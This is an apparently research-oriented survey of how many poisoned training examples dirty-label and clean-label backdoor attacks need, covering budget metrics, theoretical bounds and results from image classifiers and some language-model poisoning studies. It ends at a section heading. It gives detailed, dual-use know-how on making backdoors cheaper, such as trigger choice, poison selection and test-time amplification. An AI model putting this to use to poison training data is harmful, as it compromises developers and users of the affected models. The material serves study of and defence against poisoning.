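# How much poisoned data backdoor attacks need with false labels and with correct labels

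## Backdoors, labels and how a poisoning budget is counted

A backdoor attack on a machine-learning model plants altered examples in its training data. The trained model works normally unless an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. In a model that sorts inputs into classes, that answer is called the target class. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of US traffic signs on data that included stop signs that had a small yellow square added and were labelled as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

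In that attack, the added training examples had false labels, but a backdoor attack can also use correct ones. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) uses the example of a classifier of small photographs with "bird" as the target class. The trigger is a 3×3 black-and-white pattern in a corner of the picture. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the pattern to pictures from other classes, such as frogs and trucks, and labels them "bird". In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the same pattern to pictures of birds and keeps their correct label. Both attacks aim to make the trained model classify a frog with the pattern in its corner as a bird. Correct labels make this harder, because the model can recognise a bird by its own features without learning the pattern. The question here is how many more altered examples the attacker needs as a result.

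Whether an attacker can choose between false and correct labels depends on their role in making the dataset. Someone who only contributes data has no control over the labels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes an attacker who leaves altered pictures online for a trainer to collect, and the trainer's annotators will still label a picture of a bird "bird". The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this restriction the "label limit" and uses it to distinguish clean-label poisoning from the ordinary kind. An attacker who also annotates the data can assign any label, as can the attacker in *BadNets*, who trains the model for the customer. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) covers the opposite case, in which the attacker poisons the data by changing only the labels. Contributors also often see only part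 of the data. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a face-recognition dataset assembled from many users' photographs, where a malicious user can alter their own pictures but hardly anyone else's, and may not know who else is in the dataset. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) studies a supplier responsible for a single class. A target-class-only attacker is one who can see and alter only the target class's training data.

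### Measuring success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. In the notation of Turner and colleagues it is

Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where x is a test input, y its true class, T the operation that adds the trigger, f the trained model and t the target class. The condition y ≠ t matters because a triggered bird that comes out as a bird is no evidence of a backdoor. A low ASR isn't evidence either. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, added their trigger to the test inputs of models trained on clean data and measured an ASR of up to 5.20%.

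An attack is all-to-one if the trigger must work on inputs from every class except the target, and one-to-one if it only has to work on inputs from one chosen source class. The stop-sign attack was one-to-one. Researchers compute ASR for one-to-one attacks on the source class only, so a one-to-one ASR of 90% is not directly comparable to an all-to-one ASR of 90%.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. An attack that ruins it fails because the victim will discard the model. In Gu and colleagues' yellow-square attack, average clean accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. Clean-label attacks put all their poisons in one class and may reduce accuracy there, so Zeng and colleagues report accuracy on the target class separately. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every training image of the target class, the model learned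 to rely on the trigger alone and misclassified that entire class at test time.

Two more quantities describe how strong the trigger is. The perturbation bound (ε) is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel of a poisoned image. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 16/255 lets each value change by at most 16. Test-time amplification (γ) is the factor by which the attacker strengthens the trigger at test time relative to training. Zeng and colleagues use 16/255 for poisoning and 48/255 at test time, so γ is 3. Raising either quantity can increase ASR without adding poisoned images, so a comparison of budgets has to hold both fixed or at least report them.

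### Three ways to count a budget

Write m for the number of poisoned training examples, N for the size of the whole training set and N_t for the number of training examples in the target class. Papers report a budget in one of three forms: the poison count m itself, the global poison rate m/N, or the target-class poison rate m/N_t. The two rates are linked by

m/N = (m/N_t) × (N_t/N).

If all classes are the same size, the target-class rate is the global rate multiplied by the number of classes. CIFAR-10, which much of this research uses, has 50,000 training images in ten classes of 5,000, so 25 poisons are 25/50,000 = 0.05% of the data and 25/5,000 = 0.5% of the target class. IN-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, has 129,395 training images, of which 1,300 are in the target class. An attack with 520 poisons alters only 520/129,395 = 0.4% of the data but 520/1,300 = 40% of the target class.

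The table converts budgets from Yang et al. and Zeng et al. Its last column is N_t/N, the target class as a share of the data.

| Dataset | N | N_t | m | m/N | m/N_t | N_t/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100,000 | 500 | 50 | 0.05% | 10% | 0.5% |
| IN-100 | 129,395 | 1,300 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 1.0% |
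| CelebA-8 | 162,770 | 46,088 | 20 | 0.012% | 0.043% | 28.3% |

CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet have the same global rate, but the target-class rate is twenty times higher on Tiny-ImageNet.

The denominators are easy to mix up, even within one paper. Turner and colleagues give clean-label budgets as a share of the target class but, in an appendix, give dirty-label budgets as a share of the whole dataset. The same 75 images are therefore 1.5% in one place and 0.15% in the other. Sometimes the reader has to work out the denominator. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) test a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-100. This must be a share of the whole dataset, since 0.5% of a 500-image class would be 2.5 images. The budget is therefore 250 images, or half the class.

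A smaller complication arises when the attacker adds poisons instead of replacing existing examples, because papers divide the poison count by different totals. Guo and colleagues divide it by all examples, poisoned and benign. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, divide it by the clean examples only and call the result the mixing ratio. Adding 5,000 poisons to CIFAR-10 gives a budget of 9.1% by the first convention and 10% by the second. With 25 poisons, both round to 0.05%.

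The plain count is the best of the three forms for comparing attacks. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues argued in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) that the percentage of data poisoned is not a useful metric for comparison, because success at a fixed percentage still depends strongly on the size of the dataset. Two experiments outside ordinary image classification also support using the count. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), 300 poisoned examples gave about the same ASR whether the training set held 50,000 examples or 3,000,000. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the poisoned share of the training text fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%.

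Dilution matters when the number of poisons is only just sufficient. In the contrastive-learning experiment, 75 poisons remained effective in datasets of up to a million examples but were less effective at two and three million. Reports of clean-label attacks also need to give the target-class rate alongside the count, because an attacker can run out of examples in that class to poison.

### The clean-label ceiling

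Every clean-label poison is a member of the target class. So m can be at most N_t, and dividing both sides by N gives

m/N ≤ N_t/N.

A clean-label attack can poison at most 10% of the data in CIFAR-10, 1% in CIFAR-100 and 0.5% in Tiny-ImageNet. The usable limit is lower, because clean accuracy fell when Turner and colleagues poisoned a whole class. An attacker who contributes new pictures of birds, instead of altering those already in the set, raises both N_t and N. The inequality still holds for the enlarged dataset, but the limit rises.

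Dirty-label attacks have no such limit. The attacker can use every image outside the target class, 45,000 of them on CIFAR-10, and can exceed that number by adding images to the dataset. Gu and colleagues kept the original images and added triggered copies, up to one for every image in the training set. At that maximum, poisons make up half of the enlarged dataset.

A global poisoning rate reported for a dirty-label attack may be impossible for a clean-label one. On a dataset with 100 equal classes, for example, a clean-label attack that poisons only the target class cannot reach a global rate of 5%, because that class holds 1% of the data.

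### The budget ratio

The budget ratio compares how many poisons clean-label and dirty-label attacks need to reach the same attack success rate (ASR), say 90%, on the same dataset and with the same model and training procedure. It is the smallest poison count with which a clean-label attack reaches that ASR, divided by the smallest count with which a dirty-label attack does. A ratio of 1 means that both attacks need the same number of poisons, a ratio of 10 means that the clean-label attack needs ten times as many, and a ratio below 1 means that it needs fewer.

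The ratio of clean-label to dirty-label budgets can vary greatly depending on which two attacks are compared. On CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues found in 2019 that the *BadNets* corner pattern worked very well with about 75 falsely labelled images. With correct labels, the same pattern did little below 300 images, and even at 1,250 images only one of the ten possible target classes gave an ASR above 50%. If 75 dirty-label poisons are enough for 50%, the ratio at that ASR is above 16 for the other nine classes. But this result is for one crude trigger. With a trigger designed for clean-label use, Yang and colleagues reached an ASR of 95.72% on the same dataset with 20 correctly labelled images. Both kinds of comparison are reasonable. Keeping the trigger the same isolates the effect of the label, while comparing the best known attack of each kind shows how many poisoned images an attacker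 would actually need.

Most published comparisons fix one poison rate and report two attack success rates (ASRs). With 25 poisons on CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues measured an ASR of 88.12% for the *BadNets* trigger with false labels and 2.60% with correct ones. We can't tell from these results whether the clean-label attack would need 50 poisons or 5,000 to catch up, or whether it could catch up at all. ASR rises with the poison count, and a comparison at one rate gives only the difference in ASR at that rate. The budget ratio depends on how many poisons each attack needs to reach the same ASR.

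In the sensitivity tests of Yang and colleagues, similar gains in ASR came from very different increases in the poisoning budget. On IN-100, going from 460 poisons to 520 raised ASR from 59.23% to 83.76%, a gain of about 25 points for 13% more poisons. On CIFAR-10, going from a single poison to 20 raised it from 74.41% to 95.72%, a gain of about 21 points for twenty times as many.

Comparing attacks at a fixed poisoning rate can also hide a difference in how much poison they need. With 50 poisons on Tiny-ImageNet, Zeng and colleagues measured attack success rates of 0.39% for the *BadNets* trigger with false labels and 0.23% with correct ones. These success rates are similar only because neither attack had enough poisons to work. At a high enough poisoning rate, two attacks that need quite different amounts of poison both succeed nearly 100% of the time.

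Measuring the ratio properly takes experiments at several poison counts. Xia and colleagues did this for a related question, whether carefully selected poisons do better than random ones. They tested both at several budgets, interpolated between the results and found that selected poisons matched the ASR of random ones with 47% to 75% as many. Comparisons of clean and dirty labels at equal ASR are rarer, and a mistake with units can make them wrong. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) reports that the clean-label attack on one dataset needs 121 poisons, nearly 2% of the target class, and that this is three times the dirty-label rate. But the count it compares with those 121 poisons is about 60, or 1% of the class, which would make the ratio two.

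The ceiling also limits how large a ratio an experiment can measure. If a dirty-label attack needs 75 poisons, the largest measurable ratio is about 67 (5,000/75) on CIFAR-10 and just under 7 (500/75) on a dataset with 500 images per class. If the clean-label attack can't reach the chosen ASR within the ceiling, there is no ratio to report.

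## Why a correct label makes the trigger harder to learn

We would expect a budget ratio above 1 because nothing about a frog supports the false label "bird". Unless the model memorises the individual picture, it can fit such an example only by connecting the pattern in the corner with "bird". It can fit a correctly labelled bird without learning the pattern, because the bird itself supports the label. Yang and colleagues describe this as a competition between the trigger and the ordinary content of the target class.

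Turner and colleagues measured this competition during training. They altered 300 pictures of automobiles to make them harder to classify, added the trigger, and tracked the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The loss on these pictures was as low as on clean ones, and often lower, but without the trigger it stayed high throughout training. The model was relying on the trigger because the altered pictures contained little else it could use to classify them.

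*Wicked Oddities* explains the strength of dirty-label attacks the same way. Poisons from other classes don't resemble the target class, so they are all hard samples, meaning their given label is difficult to learn from the image. Random images from the target class are mostly easy samples.

### The pull of a single poison

The argument can be put in numbers. A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of the target class t is

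p = e^(z_t) / Σ_k e^(z_k).

Suppose that the trigger, when present, adds a weight w to the target class's score. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a poison labelled t is L = −ln p. Its derivative with respect to the trigger's weight is

dL/dw = −(1 − p).

Each training step moves w against the derivative, so one poisoned example raises w by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If the model already gives the target class a probability of 0.98, that factor is only 0.02. Turner and colleagues likewise point out that training with standard loss functions gives more weight to examples on which the model does badly.

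The table compares three poisons. Its last column comes from a two-class version of the example in which the image's contribution to the score stays fixed and only w changes. The trigger must add W = ln 49 ≈ 3.9 to the score to bring a frog with p = 0.02 up to even odds. The training needed, measured as the number of poisons times the training time, is W + [p/(1 − p)](e^W − 1), where p is now the poison's starting probability.

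| Poison | Starting p | Starting pull, 1 − p | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog with a false label | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.9 |
| Hard bird with a correct label | 0.50 | 0.50 | 52 |
| Easy bird with a correct label | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2,356 |

The starting pulls of the first and last poisons differ by a factor of 49, but that is not an estimate of the budget ratio. Even in this tiny model, the budget ratio is about 480, because the easy bird's pull shrinks further as the trigger's weight grows.

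In real training the ratio could also be far below 49, because the model can't recognise birds at the start. It gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K, so with ten classes p is about 0.1 and the pull is about 0.9 whether the label is true or false. The pull of a clean-label poison fades as the model learns to recognise birds, but the model can learn the trigger before then if the pattern is easier to learn than birds are. The pull of a dirty-label poison also fades once the model has learned the trigger. The ratio therefore depends heavily on whether the model learns the trigger or birds first, and a trigger designed to be learned quickly should need fewer poisons. With a model already trained to recognise birds, the attacker doesn't get this early period.

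### From triggered birds to triggered frogs

Clean-label attacks have a second handicap, which the pull on w doesn't reflect. The trigger appears only on birds during training, so the attacker needs its effect to carry over to frogs.

The gradients show part of the difference. The trigger can also have a weight on the "frog" score, and a poison labelled "bird" lowers that weight in proportion to the probability the model gives to "frog". That probability might be 0.95 for a falsely labelled frog, but it is at most 0.02 for an easy bird. A dirty-label poison therefore teaches the model to raise the "bird" score and lower the "frog" score when it sees the trigger, while a clean-label poison does very little to lower the "frog" score.

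An experiment by Turner and colleagues fits this account. They added random noise to pictures of dogs before adding the trigger. A little noise made the attack more effective, but a lot of noise made it ineffective, even though very noisy pictures are the hardest to classify. Their explanation is that a model trained on pictures with no recognisable content learns to use the trigger only when nothing else is there, so it classifies an ordinary test picture by its content instead. An effective poisoned picture has to be hard to classify and still contain features that the trigger must override. Falsely labelled pictures already have both properties.

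### Bounds on the error

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, proved bounds on how badly a poisoned model can do on triggered inputs. They consider two classes and an attacker who picks a random fraction m/N of the examples, adds a fixed trigger to each and labels them all with the target class. The main assumption about the data is that each class becomes less dense with distance from its centre. For common losses such as squared error, and a trigger that is long enough or doesn't point along the line between the two classes, the upper bound has the form

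error on triggered inputs ≤ (N/m) × (R + C·h).

R is the trained model's error on new data with the same mix of clean and poisoned examples, and C is a constant. h is the probability that a clean example lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the centre of its class, measured along the trigger's direction. h is small when the trigger moves inputs to where clean data are rare.

The factor N/m is there because poisons make up so little of the data that a model could be wrong about every one of them and its average error would hardly change. With 25 poisons among 50,000 examples, the factor is 2,000, so the bound guarantees an error below 10% only if R + C·h is below 0.00005. Because this is an upper bound, the attack can still succeed when that condition isn't met. Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound, but it doesn't grow without limit as m shrinks, so it gives no minimum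 number of poisons. They don't settle when an attack can succeed with a vanishing fraction of poisoned data.

Their result doesn't compare the two kinds of label either. The attacker draws poisons from both classes, so in a balanced dataset about half of them already belong to the target class and keep a correct label. They note in an appendix that the same method could handle a purely clean-label attack, but they give no bound for one. The theorem can apply to a deep network if someone can supply R for it, which is difficult.

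The corresponding result for correct labels comes from Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*. It covers neural networks of any fixed width and depth that use the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values by zero. Leaving out several smaller terms, the bound is

error on triggered inputs ≤ constant × (N_t/m) × (average loss on the poisoned training set).

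Yu and colleagues had to deal with the handicap described above: low loss on triggered birds doesn't by itself guarantee anything about triggered frogs. Their bound is useful only if the trigger meets three conditions:

- A network trained on clean data gives the target class a low probability when it classifies a target-class image with the trigger.
- The trigger looks much the same on images from the target class and from other classes. A fixed pattern meets this condition exactly.
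- What the poisoned network has learned beyond the clean one responds about equally to the trigger alone and to the trigger on an image.

The first condition amounts to making 1 − p large. A clean-label attacker who meets it has used the trigger itself to turn easy poisons into hard ones. The third condition makes the effect carry over from birds to frogs. Yu and colleagues say this condition holds, under further assumptions, when the trigger is a "shortcut", a pattern so simple that even a linear model can use it to separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

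In tests on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images and a perturbation bound of 16/255, noise designed to fool a clean network gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 22%, a shortcut pattern gave 30%, and a trigger combining the two gave 93%. At 32/255, a fixed pattern of random noise did well both at fooling a clean network and as a shortcut, and its ASR reached 99%. An attacker allowed a stronger trigger may therefore not need a carefully designed one.

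The two upper bounds can't establish how much more poisoned data one attack needs than the other, because either attack may do better than its bound. On CIFAR-10 the factor N_t/m is a tenth of N/m, but this doesn't show that clean-label attacks are easier, because the two factors multiply different quantities and Yu and colleagues' constant is unspecified. A model could concentrate all of its training loss on the m poisons, which would make their average loss N/m times the overall average. The smaller factor therefore probably reflects something absorbed into the constant.

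### Trading poisons for trigger strength

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) worked out exactly how strong the trigger must be for a given number of poisons in a very small model. Their data form two bell-shaped clusters, one per class. The attacker adds a trigger to a fraction of the source class and gives those examples the target label. As the poisoned fraction shrinks, the trigger strength needed for a given ASR grows as that fraction to the power −1/2 if the model is linear, and to the power −1/4 if the model also has one quadratic feature aligned with the trigger.

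The second case represents feature learning, in which a network changes its internal features during training instead of only reweighting fixed ones. The poisons turn the quadratic feature into a trigger detector, whose response grows much faster than a linear one as the trigger gets stronger. Doubling the trigger's strength therefore cuts the number of poisons needed to a quarter in the linear model and to a sixteenth with feature learning. A comparison between clean and dirty labels could be very inaccurate if trigger strength differs by a factor of two.

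Models trained on simulated data, some of it matched to the statistics of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, closely followed the predicted exponents. Seddik and Seddik also found that an ordinary neural network needed a weaker trigger when it learned features than when its features were frozen. But the theory covers only one neuron, false labels and unlimited data, so it uses the fraction of data poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. Seddik and Seddik present it as a counterpart to the finding that about 250 documents can backdoor language models of very different sizes. The match is loose, because the poisoned share in that experiment fell about 22-fold without the experimenters strengthening the trigger, whereas the −1/4 rule requires a trigger about 2.2 times stronger.

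A stronger trigger in training isn't always better. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) varied the trigger's strength in training but kept the test-time trigger fixed. They proved that, for linear models on similar two-cluster data, the trigger's influence on the model peaks at some finite strength and then declines. This is the same 1 − p effect: once a very strong trigger makes the poisons easy to classify, they stop influencing the model's training, even though their labels are false. A ResNet-18, a standard deep image network, behaved the same way on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned. Seddik and Seddik strengthen the trigger at test time as well, so their result doesn't conflict with this one.

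These theories agree better about the trigger's direction. Wang and colleagues and Flynn and colleagues both find that a trigger is most effective in the direction where clean data vary least. Yang and colleagues chose their checkerboard trigger for this reason, since neighbouring pixels in natural images rarely alternate between light and dark. Seddik and Seddik write that a weaker trigger is enough in high-variance directions, but their formula implies the opposite. The required strength is proportional to 1/√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where v is the trigger's direction and Σ is the covariance of the data, and this is smallest where the variance is smallest.

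The advice about direction is incomplete for clean-label attacks. Yang and colleagues give a formula for which pattern stands out most, but they test only by experiment whether training will connect that pattern with the target class. They therefore have no bound on the number of poisons.

Two further analyses consider only false labels. Feng (2025), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, derives a region near the boundary between classes where a very small number of relabelled examples causes substantial misclassification. Li and Liu, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, study a dirty-label attack on a two-layer convolutional network.

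### When one poison is enough

Under some conditions, a single poisoned example is provably enough to plant a backdoor. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can't see the training data but knows its size, a limit on the length of any example (treated as a vector) and some details of the training procedure. The attacker picks a random direction, adds one long vector in that direction to the training set and gives it the target label. To trigger the backdoor at test time, the attacker adds a multiple of the same vector to any input.

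For a linear classifier, the length r of the poison must satisfy

r > ½ (NτR + √(N²τ²R² + 4/c)),

where c sets how much the training procedure cares about fitting the data, and τ is a limit on how closely any clean example lines up with the random direction. The poison has to outweigh whatever the N clean examples contribute in that direction, so the required length grows roughly in proportion to N. For data of CIFAR-10's size and dimension, the formula asks for a poison more than 4,000 times as long as R. The attacker has saved on the number of poisons by making the one poison enormous. If the attacker knows a direction that clean data never use, such as a pixel that is always black, the requirement drops to r > 1/√c and no longer depends on N.

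Far shorter poisons worked in practice. Peinemann and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers to separate vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10. One poison no longer than the longest training image gave an ASR of 100%, but the test-time trigger was about four times as long as that image. By comparison, a trigger that changes every pixel by 16/255 is about 6% as long as an all-white picture.

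The proof extends to networks with several layers, but only if the layers are very wide and their weights stay close to their random starting values. It doesn't cover the convolutional networks that most image experiments use.

The result also doesn't show much about how clean and dirty labels differ, because the poison contains only the trigger, with no other image content that the model could learn instead. Earlier guarantees were much weaker. Peinemann and colleagues cite a bound by Manoj and Blum for linear classifiers in which the number of poisons scales as (d + 1 + ln(1/δ))/ε, where d is the number of input values, ε the permitted error on triggered inputs and δ the chance of failure. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so with a permitted error of 10% the expression exceeds 30,000 before multiplying by any constant. By comparison, Turner and colleagues needed about 75 falsely labelled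 images.

### Both labels in one model

None of these theorems compares true and false labels in the same model. Seddik and Seddik's linear model allows an easy comparison, because the same equations can be solved with the poisoned examples drawn from the target class instead.

The source class has the label +1 and the target class has the label −1. Let S be the distance from each class's centre to the midpoint between them, in units of the noise. Clean accuracy is then Φ(S), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so S = 1.5 gives 93%. Assume that the trigger is at right angles to the line between the classes when distances are measured in units of the noise. Before poisoning, the model's average output is S²/(1 + S²) on the source class and −S²/(1 + S²) on the target class. For S = 1.5, these averages are 0.69 and −0.69.

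The model's prediction is therefore off by 1.69 on a triggered source example with the false label −1, but by only 0.31 on a triggered target example with the correct label −1. With squared-error loss, an example's effect on the trigger's weight is proportional to this error. When poisons are few and the trigger is weak, the clean-label attack therefore needs 1.69/0.31 = 5.5 times as many poisons to give the trigger the same weight. In general, the ratio is 1 + 2S², so it rises as the classes become easier to tell apart, and is about 12 at 99% clean accuracy.

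The gap in poison budget is much larger at high ASR. The poisons stop changing the model once its output on them reaches −1. At that point the trigger contributes −1.69 in the dirty-label attack but only −0.31 in the clean-label one. Adding −0.31 to a source example with an average output of 0.69 leaves it at 0.38, still on the source side. As long as poisons are a small share of the data, ASR can't exceed Φ(1/S − S), or 20%, with correct labels, however strong the trigger is in training. With false labels the limit is 98%. The clean-label attack therefore can't reach 90% ASR here, so there is no budget ratio at that level.

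Tripling the trigger's strength at test time triples its contribution to −0.92, which is enough to push the average source example across the boundary and raises the clean-label limit to 69%. So an attacker who can't raise the ASR by adding more correctly labelled poisons may still be able to raise it by using a stronger trigger at test time.

The hard limit comes from squared-error loss, whose gradient is zero once the output matches the label. With cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so the easy bird in the earlier table needed a large but finite amount of training. Both calculations start from a model that already recognises the images, whereas a deep network trained from scratch learns the images and the trigger at the same time.

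## Budgets reported for dirty-label attacks

Two of the earliest papers on dirty-label attacks, both from 2017, reported poisoning rates that differed by a factor of about 1,000. Gu and colleagues reported that their attack still worked with 10% of the training data poisoned. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues reported that theirs worked with about 0.01% poisoned.

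### Were the high early rates necessary?

Besides traffic signs, Gu and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in clean images. They ran one-to-one attacks for all 90 pairs of digits, and the lowest ASR was 99.91%. They don't say how many poisons this took, but they write that the attack succeeds with "only 10%" of the training set poisoned, roughly 6,000 images, and they mention no lower share. For the traffic signs, a dataset of 8,612 images, they report an ASR of 90.3% with the yellow square, 93.7% with a picture of a flower and 94.2% with one of a bomb, also without a poison count.

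An attacker who trains the model has little reason to limit the number of poisoned examples as long as accuracy on clean inputs holds up. Gu and colleagues even changed the step size and batch size when training on the poisoned digits didn't converge.

Later experiments with similar patches used far fewer poisoned images. Turner and colleagues used 75 falsely labelled images, or 0.15% of CIFAR-10, and Zeng and colleagues reached 88.12% with 25, or 0.05%. Neither experiment used MNIST, so they don't establish the minimum for digits, but 10% was very probably a convenient choice rather than a requirement.

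Other triggers may need a high rate. Feng lists the lowest poisoning rate at which each of several attacks exceeds an ASR of 90%, and gives 10% for WaNet, which warps the image instead of adding a patch. So no single budget applies to all dirty-label attacks, even on one dataset.

Some researchers now choose the poisoning rate to reach a target ASR. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested backdoor detectors with each attack's poisoning rate set to the minimum that gave an ASR of about 90%. A budget ratio requires this kind of measurement.

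### What "about 50 poisons" refers to

Chen and colleagues attacked a face recognition network called DeepID, which they trained from scratch on a dataset of around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The attacker saw none of the clean training data and didn't know the network. A prediction counted as a success only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, which is a stricter standard than most later work used.

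People often cite this paper for blending, in which the attacker mixes a whole picture faintly into each poisoned image:

poisoned image = α × pattern + (1 − α) × original image.

The figure of about 50 poisons is for a trigger made of a pair of glasses pasted onto the face, not for whole-image blending. With medium-sized glasses, 57 poisons gave an attack success rate of around 90%. For whole-image blending on DeepID, the smallest reported number of poisons is 115.

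Those 115 poisons were enough only when the attacker made the pattern stronger at test time. With a random-noise pattern blended in at α = 0.2 during training, 115 poisons gave an attack success rate of 53.74% when the test-time strength was the same and 97.43% when it was raised to α = 0.5. Without the extra strength, even 1,154 poisons reached only 93.15%. Making the pattern 2.5 times stronger at test time therefore reduced the number of poisons needed by at least nine tenths.

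A stronger pattern in training could make the attack less successful. With the noise pattern at α = 0.1 in the test images, 1,154 poisoned training images gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 44.90% if the training pattern had the same strength, but 14.17% if it was twice as strong. This fits Flynn and colleagues' result that, for a fixed test-time trigger, strengthening the training trigger eventually reduces the ASR.

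The choice of glasses mattered about as much as amplification. In one experiment, the glasses were at 20% opacity in the poisoned images and fully opaque in the test images. Medium or large purple sunglasses needed 57 poisons for an ASR above 90%. With large black-framed reading glasses, 57 poisons gave an ASR of 7.25%, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this trigger needed ten times as many poisons. They suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

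Changing the victim's model could raise or lower the budget. Chen and colleagues took a network already trained on clean faces and retrained only its last layer on poisoned data. With the noise pattern, 11 poisons gave an ASR of 99.86%. With a blended cartoon of Hello Kitty, the same network needed 1,154 poisons for an ASR of 92.70%, whereas 230 had given 95.70% on DeepID at the same blending strengths.

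The paper also reports an attack that reaches an ASR of 100% with only five poisons, but its goal is much narrower. The trigger is one particular photograph, and the attack only has to work on slightly noisy copies of it. It therefore isn't a fair comparison for attacks whose trigger must work on any face.

The global rate of 0.01% may also understate the poisons' share of training. The dataset had many more pictures of some people than of others, so Chen and colleagues drew 90 images per person, or 115,470 images, for each pass through the data. The 57 poisons are 0.05% of that total.

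### Choosing which images to poison

Attackers in these early papers picked the images to poison at random. Xia and colleagues asked whether some choices are better, using a blended trigger with α = 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-16 network. They counted how often the model "forgot" each poisoned image during training, meaning it assigned the image to the target class at one step and to another class at the next. Of 2,500 poisoned images, the model never forgot 66.1%.

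Those easy poisons contributed little to the attack. When Xia and colleagues removed 40% of the poisons, starting with the least forgotten, the ASR barely fell. When they removed poisons at random instead, it began falling right away. Adding more poisons to the training set didn't increase the number that the model forgot more than once. They attribute this to the trigger becoming too easy to learn, which is the fading pull described earlier.

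The selection method starts with a random pool of the desired size. The attacker trains a model on it, discards the half of the pool that the model forgot least often, refills the pool at random, and repeats the process ten times. The savings noted earlier, 25% to 53% of the poisons, apply to an attacker who knows the victim's training setup.

The saving depends on the target ASR. In one of their experiments, the attacker replaced the entire pool in every round, which amounts to choosing at random. The results for that setting and for the standard method are:

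| Poisons | m/N | ASR, random choice | ASR, selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 87.6% | 92.1% |
| 750 | 1.5% | 93.2% | 96.6% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 96.3% | 99.0% |
| 1,750 | 3.5% | 97.0% | 99.1% |

By linear interpolation, random choice needs about 700 poisons to match the ASR of 500 selected ones, but about 1,600 to match that of 750. The random curve flattens as it rises, so a small gain in ASR near the top requires many more poisons. A budget ratio measured at 97% ASR could therefore differ considerably from one measured at 90%.

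The table also shows how much the trigger matters. When the images to poison were chosen at random, a faintly blended trigger took 500 images to reach about the same ASR that Zeng and colleagues got from 25 images with a corner patch, although the two experiments used different training setups.

Xia and colleagues tested whether the method's advantage came from favouring classes that resemble the target. When the target was "truck", it chose mostly automobiles. But random poisons with the same mix of classes had an average ASR of 95.8%, against 95.7% for an even mix, so the advantage came from the individual images.

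This advantage is less certain when the attacker doesn't know the victim's setup. Xia and colleagues report savings of 9% to 59% when the victim used a different network or different training settings. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) found that such selection methods work less well when the attacker's trial run differs from the victim's training. It proposes skipping the trial run and choosing images by how similar each is to its poisoned version and how diverse the chosen set is. The two findings are compatible, since a saving of 9% is far below the 53% achieved at best in the known setup.

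Later work still selects which samples to poison, but uses smaller budgets. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) also found that easily forgotten samples are the most valuable. *Diversity Matters* (2026) compares selection methods using only 20 poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, or 0.04% of the data, so a few bad choices use up much of the budget.

The largest reported effect of which poisons are used is on a language model, LLaMA-3-8B. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), attack success rates ranged from 3% to 80% across different sets of poisons drawn from the same pool, with the number of poisons and everything else about the attack fixed. A single random draw is therefore weak evidence about how many poisons an attacker needs.

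### Optimizing the trigger or the poisoned images

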